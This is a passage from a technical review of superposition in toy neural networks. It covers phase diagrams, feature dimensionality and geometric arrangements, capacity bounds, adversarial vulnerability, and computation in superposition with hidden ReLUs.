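Every point on the diagram represents a different network, trained from scratch on its own data. Crossing a boundary means changing the data, so the diagram gives no reason to expect a single network to jump from one arrangement to another during training. Such jumps are a different phenomenon. Chen and colleagues observed them as sudden drops in loss while keeping the data distribution fixed, and explicitly set aside transitions caused by changing it.

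Chen and colleagues studied a third kind of transition in the Bayesian posterior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is given the examples. With six features and two hidden units, the posterior favoured pentagons when there were few examples and hexagons when there were more. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples, close to the theoretical prediction of about 600. The hexagon fits the data better but is more complex by their measure (8.5 against 7), and the better fit outweighs the added complexity only when there are enough examples. They conjectured that every jump in training has a counterpart in the posterior. The reverse does not seem to hold, since they never saw training turn a pentagon into a hexagon.

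Neubauer and Assis extended this work to denser data in an informal project that they describe as unfinished. They again used six features and two hidden units. At each sparsity, they trained 200 networks from each of two kinds of starting point. At sparsities of 0.964 and above, the best solutions were hexagons, but networks that started from a noisy four-cornered shape seldom found them. At 0.938 the best solution was a pentagon, and at 0.811 the best were four-cornered. The best arrangement therefore changed with the data, as in a phase diagram, but many networks didn't reach it. Some features began with a small weight and a large negative bias and stayed unused during training. An empirical diagram therefore reflects the starting weights as well as the data.

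### Larger models

The comparison between p and p² still applies in models with thousands of features. Guo and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layer and the average number of features active at once, E, in networks with 10,000 equally important features. They mapped where the networks switch from representing only some features to representing all of them.

Guo and colleagues explain the boundary by comparing the error from dropping a single feature with the interference from representing it. The error doesn't depend on the layer's width. The interference grows faster with E than the error does, but shrinks as the layer gets wider. For n features, the two balance at a width proportional to E log(n/E), when E is large but much smaller than n. With n = 10,000 features and an average of E = 50 active, that width is about 265 times a constant of order one.

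Well below the critical width, the loss grows in proportion to E and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, the loss grows roughly with E² and falls in inverse proportion to the width. The E and E² scalings correspond to the smaller model's p for dropping and p² for sharing. The paper's experiments matched both patterns.

Superposition begins before this boundary, since even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The fraction of represented features also rises smoothly to 1, and the transition becomes strictly sharp only in the limit of a very large model. The boundary differs in both respects from those in the two-feature diagram.

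Guo and colleagues show that when features are rare, independent and equally important, a network without superposition can always reduce its error by adding one more feature opposite an existing one. This removes error of order p and adds error of order p². Making the layer wider doesn't change this until there is a dimension for every feature. The result weakens Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that, if superposition is a phase with sharp edges, every model may have some regime without it and researchers might be able to push models there. Their suggestion could still work if training penalised superposition, but reconstruction error would be higher.

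Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner study a version of the model that cubes each output. They prove that sharing d hidden units among features raises the benefit from d to d³ when the density is below about 1/d³. With ten hidden units, the benefit is roughly a hundred times larger at densities below about 0.001. In denser data the benefit levels off, and for bell-shaped values it can't exceed a constant times d. Features that don't overlap already reduce the loss by an amount proportional to pd, where p is the density. When almost every feature is active, pd is close to d, so sharing can help by at most a constant factor. Between these extremes, their upper and lower bounds don't meet, and their simulations didn't settle how much sharing helps.

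### Other tasks and activation functions

The phase diagram also depends on the network's task. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that computes a weighted sum of its squared inputs, instead of reconstructing them, with fewer neurons than inputs. The best solution depends on how much the loss falls as a feature receives more of a dimension. It splits dimensions among several features if the returns diminish, but gives each feature a whole dimension or nothing if they increase.

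The kurtosis of the inputs, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values, determines which case applies. Sharing helps only if the kurtosis is above 3, its value for a bell curve. Sparse inputs have high kurtosis. For inputs that are active with probability p and whose active values are spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing helps only if the density p is below 0.6.

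With six features, three neurons and a density of 0.1, their formulas imply that a feature shares dimensions if its importance is between 0.18 and 2.1 times that of the others. A feature more than 2.5 times as important as the rest always gets its own dimension, however sparse the data. In the reconstruction model with the same numbers of features and dimensions, by contrast, features remained in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others.

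Scherlis and colleagues also trained both models with the ReLU, the square and the GeLU (a smoother variant of the ReLU) as activation functions. Their own model's diagram kept the same general shape with all three. The reconstruction model's diagrams looked quite different across functions, as Sachan had reported in a comment on the original paper. Sparsity favours sharing in all these models, but the position and shape of the boundaries depend on the task and activation function.

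### Why a language model's features have no place on the diagram

The phase diagram describes a toy model, so it doesn't reliably predict whether a real network stores a feature in superposition, even given estimates of the feature's rarity and importance. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives an example that invites this use. Language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who probably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads).

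Suppose instead that feature 1 is active with probability p₁ and feature 2 with probability p₂. Dropping feature 2 now gives a loss of rp₂/3, and the pair gives a loss of (1 + r)p₁p₂/6. The pair has the lower loss when p₁ < 2r/(1 + r), a condition that doesn't depend on p₂. So whether adding a rare feature to an occupied dimension lowers the loss depends on how often the *other* feature is active. The rarity of the person in the example isn't enough to decide this, because one also has to know which features would share the dimension and how often they occur.

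The importance axis is even harder to apply to a language model. The model's loss contains no importance weights, only errors in predicting text, so a feature's importance would have to be inferred from how much the predictions worsen without it, which varies with the context. Both axes also presuppose a list of features, but as Shi and colleagues point out, the features of a trained network are usually unknown, and researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights. A feature's measured frequency therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

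The diagram does support the claim that, all else being equal, features that rarely occur together add less loss when they share dimensions. Researchers can test this in a real network by changing how often two properties occur together in the training data. They can't get a numerical threshold from the diagram, because even in networks with a handful of weights the threshold depends on the biases, the weight decay, the distribution of values and the activation function.

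## The geometric shapes features form and whether real networks show them

The phase diagram groups every way of sharing a dimension into one outcome, but antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons divide dimensions differently. Elhage and colleagues introduced a number that distinguishes these cases and used it to find that trained networks use only a few arrangements, mostly regular shapes.

### How much of a dimension a feature gets

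The number is called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

As before, Ŵᵢ is the arrow for feature i rescaled to length 1. The sum runs over all features, including i itself, so the denominator is the earlier overlap measure plus ‖Wᵢ‖². A feature whose arrow is at right angles to all the others has D = 1. When all the arrows are equally long, the length cancels, and D is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between feature i's arrow and every arrow, including its own.

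| Shape | Sum of squared cosines | D | Features × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair (1 dimension) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle (2 dimensions) | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon (2 dimensions) | 1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 5/2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron (3 dimensions) | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 | 3 |

In each row, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the total was also about m in their larger networks when the features were packed efficiently, but they did not explain why. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained it in a comment published with their paper.

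Zhang used the leverage score, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra. In any direction x, feature i contributes some share of the total Σⱼ (Wⱼ · x)². Its leverage score is the largest such share over all directions, and the leverage scores of all the features add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. Dᵢ is feature i's share along its own arrow, so it can't exceed the leverage score, and the dimensionalities can't add up to more than m. They add up to m when the arrows are spread so evenly that Σⱼ (Wⱼ · x)² is the same in every direction, because each feature's share is then largest along its own arrow. Mathematicians call such a set of arrows a tight frame. Several tight frames at right angles to each other also reach the limit.

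The earlier features A and B, with arrows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are packed inefficiently. Each has D = 1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.74, so together they account for only 1.47 of the two dimensions.

Like the overlap measure, D ignores signs, so rotating B to (−0.6, 0.8) leaves it unchanged. D also can't identify a shape. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that n arrows of length 1 forming a tight frame in m dimensions all have D = m/n. A cube and a square antiprism (a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees) both put eight points in three dimensions, so both give 3/8. D describes only the arrows and, as Shi and colleagues point out, specifies neither a decoder nor an accuracy. They also show that D is identical to the "capacity" that Scherlis and colleagues defined for their own toy model.

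### Four hundred identical features

To see which shapes training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 hidden units on 400 equally important, equally sparse features, varying the sparsity from one network to the next. They first plotted m/‖W‖²_F, where m is the number of hidden units and ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared lengths of all the arrows. Each represented feature adds about 1 to that sum, so the ratio is roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature. As the data became sparser, the curve fell, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At the 1/2 plateau, the networks stored about 60 features in 30 dimensions as antipodal pairs.

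With dense, identical features, the network can use any 30-dimensional slice of the feature space, because nothing favours one set of 30 features over another. In the linear solution, the squared lengths add up to 30, as they would if 30 features had a dimension each, but they are spread over all 400 features, so the average D is 30/400, or 0.075. The plateau at 1 therefore doesn't show that 30 features have a dimension each, and the average has to be read together with the individual values.

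Plotting D for each feature separately showed clusters at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, besides the dropped features at 0. These match tetrahedra, triangles, antipodal pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the paper's authors, report that having more features compete for space often gave cleaner clusters, particularly in very sparse data, and that longer training seemed to help too. A student whose plot is blurred could try either change.

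### Why the shapes are small

If a fixed number of arrows have length 1, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time, the loss depends only on the angles between the arrows. Training then amounts to spreading points apart on a sphere. This resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. For eight electrons, the solution is the square antiprism rather than the more familiar cube, and Elhage and colleagues also saw the antiprism.

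In 30 dimensions, the networks built many small shapes at right angles to each other rather than a single elaborate one. The ReLU explains much of this, because it keeps negative overlap from adding error, which favours arrangements with no positive overlap. In k dimensions, a group of more than k + 1 arrows with no positive dot products must split into smaller groups at right angles to each other. The largest group that doesn't split has k + 1 arrows, and if these are evenly spaced, each has D = k/(k + 1). That gives 1/2 for the pair, 2/3 for the triangle and 3/4 for the tetrahedron.

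The same geometry helps explain the plateau at 1/2. If no two arrows overlap positively, m dimensions hold at most 2m arrows, and a network reaches that number only by arranging them all in opposite pairs. A network can store more only by using shapes such as the pentagon and the antiprism, in which some arrows overlap positively. Those overlaps require the negative biases that distort the pentagon's readings.

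Splitting also explains why the plot has no cluster at D = 3/5, the value five features would have if they divided three dimensions evenly. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. This shape consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles, so three of its features have D = 2/3 and two have D = 1/2. Elhage and colleagues suggested that splitting also helps by limiting each feature's interference to the few others in its own shape, so false signals from many features seldom add up.

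### Breaking the symmetry

*Toy Models of Superposition* says this structure seemed "too elegant to be true". Identical, independent features are also the most likely to produce regular shapes, so the paper goes on to test unequal features.

Toy Models of Superposition started with the five-feature pentagon, at a density of 0.05, and varied how often one feature was active. The other four arrows moved away from that feature when it was active more often and toward it when it was active less often. Below a certain frequency, the model dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four in two antipodal pairs. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that frequency, so the pentagon deforms gradually until the model switches suddenly to the pairs.

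Correlation changes more, because the case for sharing a dimension rests on features rarely being active together. The earlier calculation for two equally important features and one hidden unit, without biases, shows how much. The first row recalls its results for independent features, and the other two rows repeat it for correlated ones:

| When the features are active | Drop one | Opposite arrows (1, −1) | Merged arrows (0.71, 0.71) |
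|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | p/3 | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Always together | p/3 | p/3 | p/12 |
| Never together | p/3 | 0 | p/3 |

Two features that are never active together can share a dimension without increasing the loss if their arrows point in opposite directions. If the features always occur together, opposite arrows cancel, and the loss is no lower than if the network dropped one feature. Merging the features gives a quarter of that loss. The network then stores only their sum and estimates each feature as half of it, as principal component analysis would.

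Elhage and colleagues created sets of correlated features by using one random draw to determine whether all the features in a set were zero, while still drawing their values separately. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time. The networks placed correlated features at right angles when there was enough space and side by side when there was less. With even less space, they merged the features. Anticorrelated features tended to be opposite each other.

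Six features in three correlated pairs, stored in two dimensions, went through the last two stages. When the data was very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the data became denser, the members of each pair moved closer together until they merged. Two sets of three correlated features, stored in three dimensions, usually formed an octahedron, which has six corners on three perpendicular axes. Each axis had one feature from each set at opposite ends, so features in the same set were at right angles to each other.

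Similarly, in larger networks, two correlated sets of features overlapped with each other, while the features within each set were nearly at right angles. If real networks also do this, a researcher who studies only one kind of input, such as legal text, might see little superposition among the features active there. But Elhage and colleagues warned that an account valid for one kind of input doesn't support safety claims about all inputs.

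### Correlations from real text

Bundles of features switched on by a single random draw are still very artificial. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the toy network but took its data from Wikipedia articles. Each of their 10,000 features is a common word, set to 1 if the word appears in a passage and 0 otherwise. The experimenter still knows every feature, but the correlations now come from real text.

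With 200 hidden units, the words' arrows mainly formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports, rather than regular shapes. The clusters weakened with 800 units and came back when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 units, the arrows for the twelve months lay in a circle in calendar order. Researchers have also found this arrangement in language models. Principal component analysis of the month words in the raw data gave the same circle, so the circle comes from the data and does not depend on the ReLU.

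Interference between correlated features can be useful, although the standard account treats it as noise. If two features always have the same value a, and both are represented in a single dimension with weight 0.71, the readout of the first feature receives a/2 from itself and a/2 from the second, which adds up to the correct value. The effect is weaker for the words "December" and "Christmas", where the presence of one is evidence for the other. Prieto and colleagues call this interference constructive. A ReLU and a negative bias can still remove any remaining harmful interference.

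Weight decay favours solutions that use only the main patterns of correlation in the data, because they need smaller weights. Their squared weights add up to m, the number of hidden units. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a vector of length about 1 for every represented feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. With 10,000 words as features and 800 hidden units, the correlation-based solution's total is about a twelfth of the ReLU solution's.

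This seems to conflict with the finding that weight decay can remove superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control the amount of superposition, and large values left only about m features represented. But their features were independent, so a network could reduce its weights only by shortening or dropping arrows. When features are correlated, a network can also reduce its weights by letting related features help reconstruct each other.

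Prieto and colleagues also trained a small network on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden units, the feature vectors formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. So the familiar shapes can still form when data is correlated, but whether they do depends on the number of hidden units as well as on the data.

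The shapes also depend on the task. Shi and colleagues note that in the model that computes a weighted sum of squared inputs, the objective favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms many small shapes. The pentagons a student finds depend on independent features, squared error and a ReLU readout, and can disappear if any of the three changes.

### How many features fit

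Any arrangement, regular or not, can hold only a limited number of features, and the limit depends on whether "hold" means fitting in their directions or recovering the features from their sum. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, but this doesn't tell us how many features can be recovered. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the difference with colours. They place red, green and blue at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. White light contains equal amounts of all three, so the arrows cancel and white lands on the same point as black, where no decoder can separate the two. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, every mixture has its own point.

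The limit therefore depends on k, the number of features active at once. Results from compressed sensing show that recovering any combination of k active features out of n takes on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. With k fixed, n can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. But if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, then k is about pn and grows along with n, so n can grow only in proportion to m, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The number of features per dimension is then at most a constant times 1/(p log(1/p)). This expression is about 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001, and it has the same form as the critical width that Guo and colleagues found for representing every feature. For trained networks, the bound is a guide and not a hard limit, because the theorem assumes nearly exact recovery of every allowed input, while training only minimises the average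 error.

The theorem also allows for the more powerful decoders used in compressed sensing. Ivanitskiy and colleagues asked what the toy model's single ReLU readout can do when each feature is 0 or 1 and it only has to identify the active ones. Their answer depends on whether the readout must work for every combination of active features or only for most.

One of the paper's examples represents 50 features as arrows of length 1 in 25 dimensions, where the dot product of any two arrows is 1/7 or −1/7. The largest overlap among 50 such arrows in that space cannot be smaller than 1/7. If three features are active, an inactive feature has a reading of at most 3/7 and an active one has a reading of at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between these values separates them. With four active features, both limits become 4/7 and the threshold fails for some combinations, although the paper shows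 one set of six active features that a single threshold can identify.

In general, the guaranteed number grows like √m for such arrangements. If the arrows are spread evenly with small overlaps and the active features are chosen at random, positive and negative interference partly cancel, and the readout succeeds with high probability for up to the order of m/log n active features. These results leave out constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many features a particular language model holds. They do show that a network can work well on typical inputs and still fail on unusual combinations of features.

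### What measurements of language models show

Computing D for a language model requires knowing its features, so Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. The last step of a language model, called the head, scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation vector by a matrix with one row per token. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so these rows must overlap.

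They began with a toy model in which some features were much more frequent than others, as words are. They also modified training to push every arrow towards length 1, which forces the network to represent nearly every feature. The frequent features spread out almost evenly instead of forming separate small shapes. Their mean squared overlap was close to the lowest possible, which is about 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. The rarer features overlapped more. The loss fell in proportion to 1/m over a wide range of frequency distributions.

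Liu and colleagues then measured the heads of four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1.

The first measurement is good evidence that the token directions overlap, but it provides almost no information about the shapes they form. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible mean is only 2% below the random one. Clusters could also go undetected, because if every token had ten close relatives with an overlap of 0.5, the mean would rise by only about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with regular shapes, with the clusters that Prieto and colleagues found, and with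 no structure at all.

The link to the loss is weaker evidence. Larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the layers must also contribute to the loss. They assume that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the head, not the intermediate layers, and that a matching exponent doesn't identify the cause. A more direct test would vary the interference at a fixed model size and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

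None of this shows pentagons or tetrahedra in a language model. According to Prieto and colleagues, researchers who have looked at individual features have found clusters of related features and ordered circles instead. For real networks, the evidence so far supports Elhage and colleagues' doubts about the geometry more than the geometry itself.

### Overlap and adversarial examples

Overlap may also make networks easier to fool. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to cause a large error. With superposition, an attacker can simultaneously nudge all the features that interfere with a readout, each in the most harmful direction.

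Elhage and colleagues tested this on the toy model by changing its inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. The definition of D may explain this. If feature i has an arrow of length 1 and we ignore the ReLU, the worst change of size δ shifts its readout by δ/√Dᵢ, so the squared error is proportional to 1/Dᵢ. Such an attack makes many features slightly active together, which almost never happens in the sparse training data.

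If superposition were the main reason that real networks are vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce superposition. This training did reduce it in the toy model, although eliminating it took attacks of 80% of the input's length. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on image classifiers in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a wider network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, and computed an effective number of features from how evenly the activity was spread over those directions. This number is 100 when activity is spread equally over 100 directions and about 1 when it is concentrated in one.

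On simple tasks with ample network capacity, adversarial training made the networks more robust and increased their effective number of features. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, it reduced the number. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the simple hypothesis is wrong, because robustness can improve while their measure of superposition rises. That measure correlated well with the true amount of superposition in toy models (r = 0.94), but in a real classifier it depends on what the sparse autoencoder finds. It also counts features without measuring the angles between them, which the toy model's attack relies on. A network could in principle gain features and still reduce the overlaps that matter most.

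More recent controlled experiments support the original mechanism. Shi and colleagues describe work by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), who trained small classifiers on artificial data and found that the most effective attacks closely followed the pattern of overlap between the classes. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. However, widening a layer changes more than the overlap, and adversarial examples have other well-supported explanations. Overlap is enough to make a small network vulnerable, but it is still unknown how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers it explains.

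## Adding a hidden ReLU: storing features versus computing with them

The shapes in the standard model reveal nothing about single neurons. To study those, a common extension of the exercise applies a ReLU to each hidden unit:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden layer now has a privileged basis, so a student can read W directly. Each row of W shows how strongly each feature drives one neuron.

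### Neurons with one feature and neurons with several

Elhage and colleagues trained this model with 10 features and 5 hidden neurons, making each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Such small networks were hard to optimise, so they trained 1,000 at each sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. As the data became sparser, the neurons went from representing one feature each to representing a few, and then more. At some sparsities, a single network had some neurons that represented one feature and others that represented several. The best arrangement stayed the same over ranges of sparsity before changing, much like the phases of individual features.

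Antipodal pairs no longer work with a hidden ReLU, because a neuron with weights 1 and −1 computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is zero whenever feature 2 is active alone. Instead, each feature typically corresponded to a set of neurons.

An example built by hand shows how this can work. Five neurons form ten different pairs, so each of ten features can have its own pair. Each feature has a weight of 0.71 (1/√2) to both neurons in its pair and −0.71 to the other three. If one feature is active alone at strength x, its two neurons each hold 0.71x and the rest hold zero, so its readout is x. The readout of a feature that shares one neuron with it is x/2 − x/2 = 0. The readout of a feature that shares none is −x, which the output ReLU turns into zero. Five neurons can therefore reproduce any one of ten features exactly, at every strength and without a bias. But if two features that share a neuron are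 both active at 1, all four features whose pairs include that neuron have a readout of 1, even though two of them are inactive.

### A ReLU that training works around

Elhage and colleagues found a serious weakness in this model. The task is still to copy the input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with that. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where a ReLU changes nothing. The hidden layer then holds Wx plus a constant, which the output bias can cancel, so the model is equivalent to the one without a hidden ReLU. Without hidden biases, a network with enough features can simulate a bias by averaging over many features. This is partly why the published runs used only ten features.

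Neel Nanda describes making a similar mistake when he first explored the setup, putting a ReLU on the hidden layer and none on the output. The results looked interesting, but he later called the idea "totally wrong-headed". The input already contains all the features and the narrow layer only has to carry them through, so a ReLU there gets in the way. A ReLU is useful at the output, where it removes false readings. Nanda's network learned a large positive hidden bias, which made the hidden layer linear, and a large negative output bias to cancel it.

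Nanda argues that toy models may be harder to work on than real transformers, contrary to what people new to the field often assume, because it is hard to find a toy that is simple enough to analyse and still contains the thing one wants to understand. He had seen several projects fail because an interesting toy left out a key part of the original problem. He recommends writing down every assumption and looking for differences from real models before starting the analysis. For the hidden-ReLU model, a student can also count how often each neuron is at zero, because the ReLU has no effect on a neuron that is never zero.

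### A task that needs the hidden ReLU

Elhage and colleagues solved the problem by changing the task. The inputs now range from −1 to 1 when active, and the network must output the absolute value of each one. No weighted sum can do this, but two ReLU neurons can:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The weights into and out of the hidden layer are now separate matrices. With 3 features and 6 neurons, the trained network used exactly this formula, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side. Students comparing their own weights with the published ones should rescale them first, because doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

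The larger version has 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if neurons aren't shared. Each feature is 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the top 20 carry about 99% of the total importance. Each neuron represented a single feature when the data was dense, but with sparse enough data, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

In between, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron seems to have a single meaning if one examines only the inputs that activate it most strongly, but the other features show up at lower activations. Researchers had reported the same pattern in language models.

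### Asymmetric superposition

In one trained network, only a few neurons were shared between features. Elhage and colleagues traced how the sharing worked and found two copies of an arrangement they call asymmetric superposition.

Suppose one neuron handles the positive side of feature 1 and the negative side of feature 2. With input weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, either feature causes a false reading of the other as large as the true reading. Changing the input weights to 2 and −½ and the output weights to ½ and 2 keeps both true readings correct but makes the interference lopsided. Feature 1 then causes a false reading of 4 in feature 2, while feature 2 causes a false reading of only 0.25 in feature 1.

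A second neuron, active when feature 1 is positive, cancels the large error by strongly inhibiting the output for feature 2. In this example, a contribution of −4 would be just enough. A more negative contribution would push the output below zero, and the final ReLU would set it to zero.

| Active input | Correct outputs for features 1 and 2 | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Unequal weights with inhibition |
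|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 0 |
| Feature 2 at −1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 |

With equal weights, the same inhibition would remove one false reading and leave the other at full size. Unequal weights concentrate the interference where a single inhibiting neuron can remove it. This arrangement saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also has another use, since two neurons could handle the two sides separately.

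### Storing many features and computing many functions

These experiments support two different claims. The pentagon shows that a layer can *store* more features than it has dimensions, which Nanda calls bottleneck superposition. The absolute-value network shows that a layer can also *compute* more nonlinear functions than its neurons could compute separately, while the features overlap. Nanda calls this neuron superposition. He considers bottleneck superposition unavoidable in language models, which have far more tokens than dimensions. He was much less sure about neuron superposition, because nonlinear functions make interference worse.

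Computing with features can also need far more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound for networks that output ANDs, each of which is 1 if two particular inputs are both 1. A design that can be set to output N given ANDs in any order must be capable of about N! behaviours, and specifying one takes roughly N log N bits. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has only m² weights, so if there are few layers and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least on the order of √(N log N).

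For a million ANDs, that is about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constants. Storing a million features, with only a few active at once, takes a number of dimensions proportional to log N, which is about 20. Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound doesn't apply to every individual task. A network built for one fixed, regular set of ANDs can be much smaller.

One such fixed task is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction in which every neuron contributes to many ANDs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of A and B, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Other active inputs sometimes switch these neurons on too, but this happens rarely enough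 for the average to be accurate if few inputs are active.

Shi and colleagues highlight another result from the same work, that suitable *random* networks already make all the pairwise ANDs approximately readable. Being able to read "A and B" from a layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it.

Not every efficient use of neurons involves superposition either. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a network trained to recognise pairs of names. The network partly used the expected superposition mechanism, but some neurons used a different encoding that lets two neurons memorise any number of pairs. For example, both names in each pair could be given the same number, and the neurons could compute the absolute difference between the two input names' numbers, which is zero only for a match.

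### Did 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

Hand-built constructions don't show that training finds such solutions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, seemed to have a trained example, which they called compressed computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the network as having 100 features and 50 ReLU neurons, with a target output of x + ReLU(x) for each feature value x. A fixed random matrix maps the features into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which carries x past the neurons to the output.

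The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and appeared to treat all the features alike. The obvious solution, computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest, has a higher loss. Ignoring a ReLU gives an average loss of 1/6 when its feature is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the advantage to the residual stream. The 100 random directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so a little of each feature leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons have to correct this as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target is therefore ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the features.

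When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the obvious solution. Random mixing matrices restored the advantage, and up to a point, larger ones gave a lower loss. But mixing might only have helped training find a clever solution that would also work without it. To test this, they continued training a network without mixing after first training it with mixing. The loss immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, but several different tests support the same conclusion.

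The result also has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose we set one feature at a time to 1 and write the outputs in a 100-by-100 table. A perfect table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Every output is a weighted sum of the same 50 neurons, with no ReLU afterwards, so the actual table has rank at most 50. The squared differences between such a table and the perfect one always add up to at least 50, which is what the obvious solution gives. So on inputs with at most one active feature, no choice of weights can beat 0.083. Mixing makes some directions in the perfect table stronger and others weaker, so a network can then gain by keeping the strongest 50. Bhagat and colleagues hadn't fully worked out the mechanism, but this fits their finding that the neurons mostly used the top 50 directions of the mixing matrix.

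Heimersheim, who co-wrote that criticism, later helped produce a more convincing example. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual path and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5. With the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen, so the loss heavily penalizes ignoring a feature completely.

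Under squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the others. With every exponent Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, it handled all 100 about equally well. In the fourth-power network, each feature strongly activated its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was in 10 to 12 of these sets. To test whether the sets identify the features, they moved the activations produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was then the largest. They also rebuilt the network using only the list of sets and three numbers. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for the obvious solution.

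This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the computation is imprecise. A feature at 1 produces an output of about 0.81. The rank argument still applies, so the squared error for a single feature at 1 must average at least 0.5, and the low output accounts for only 0.04 of that. The rest must come from the other 99 outputs, with errors of roughly 0.07 each. The fourth-power loss hardly penalises errors that small, but under squared error they add up to as much as ignoring half the features. Whether the network "computes 100 functions" therefore depends on how much noise the next layer can tolerate. The task also makes it easy for features to share neurons, since every neuron already computes a ReLU.

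*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports a similar code in a network trained to identify which of its inputs are active. It compares the code to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records each item by switching on several shared positions. That network's mechanism isn't fully explained yet either.

### Weights that are by-products of overlap

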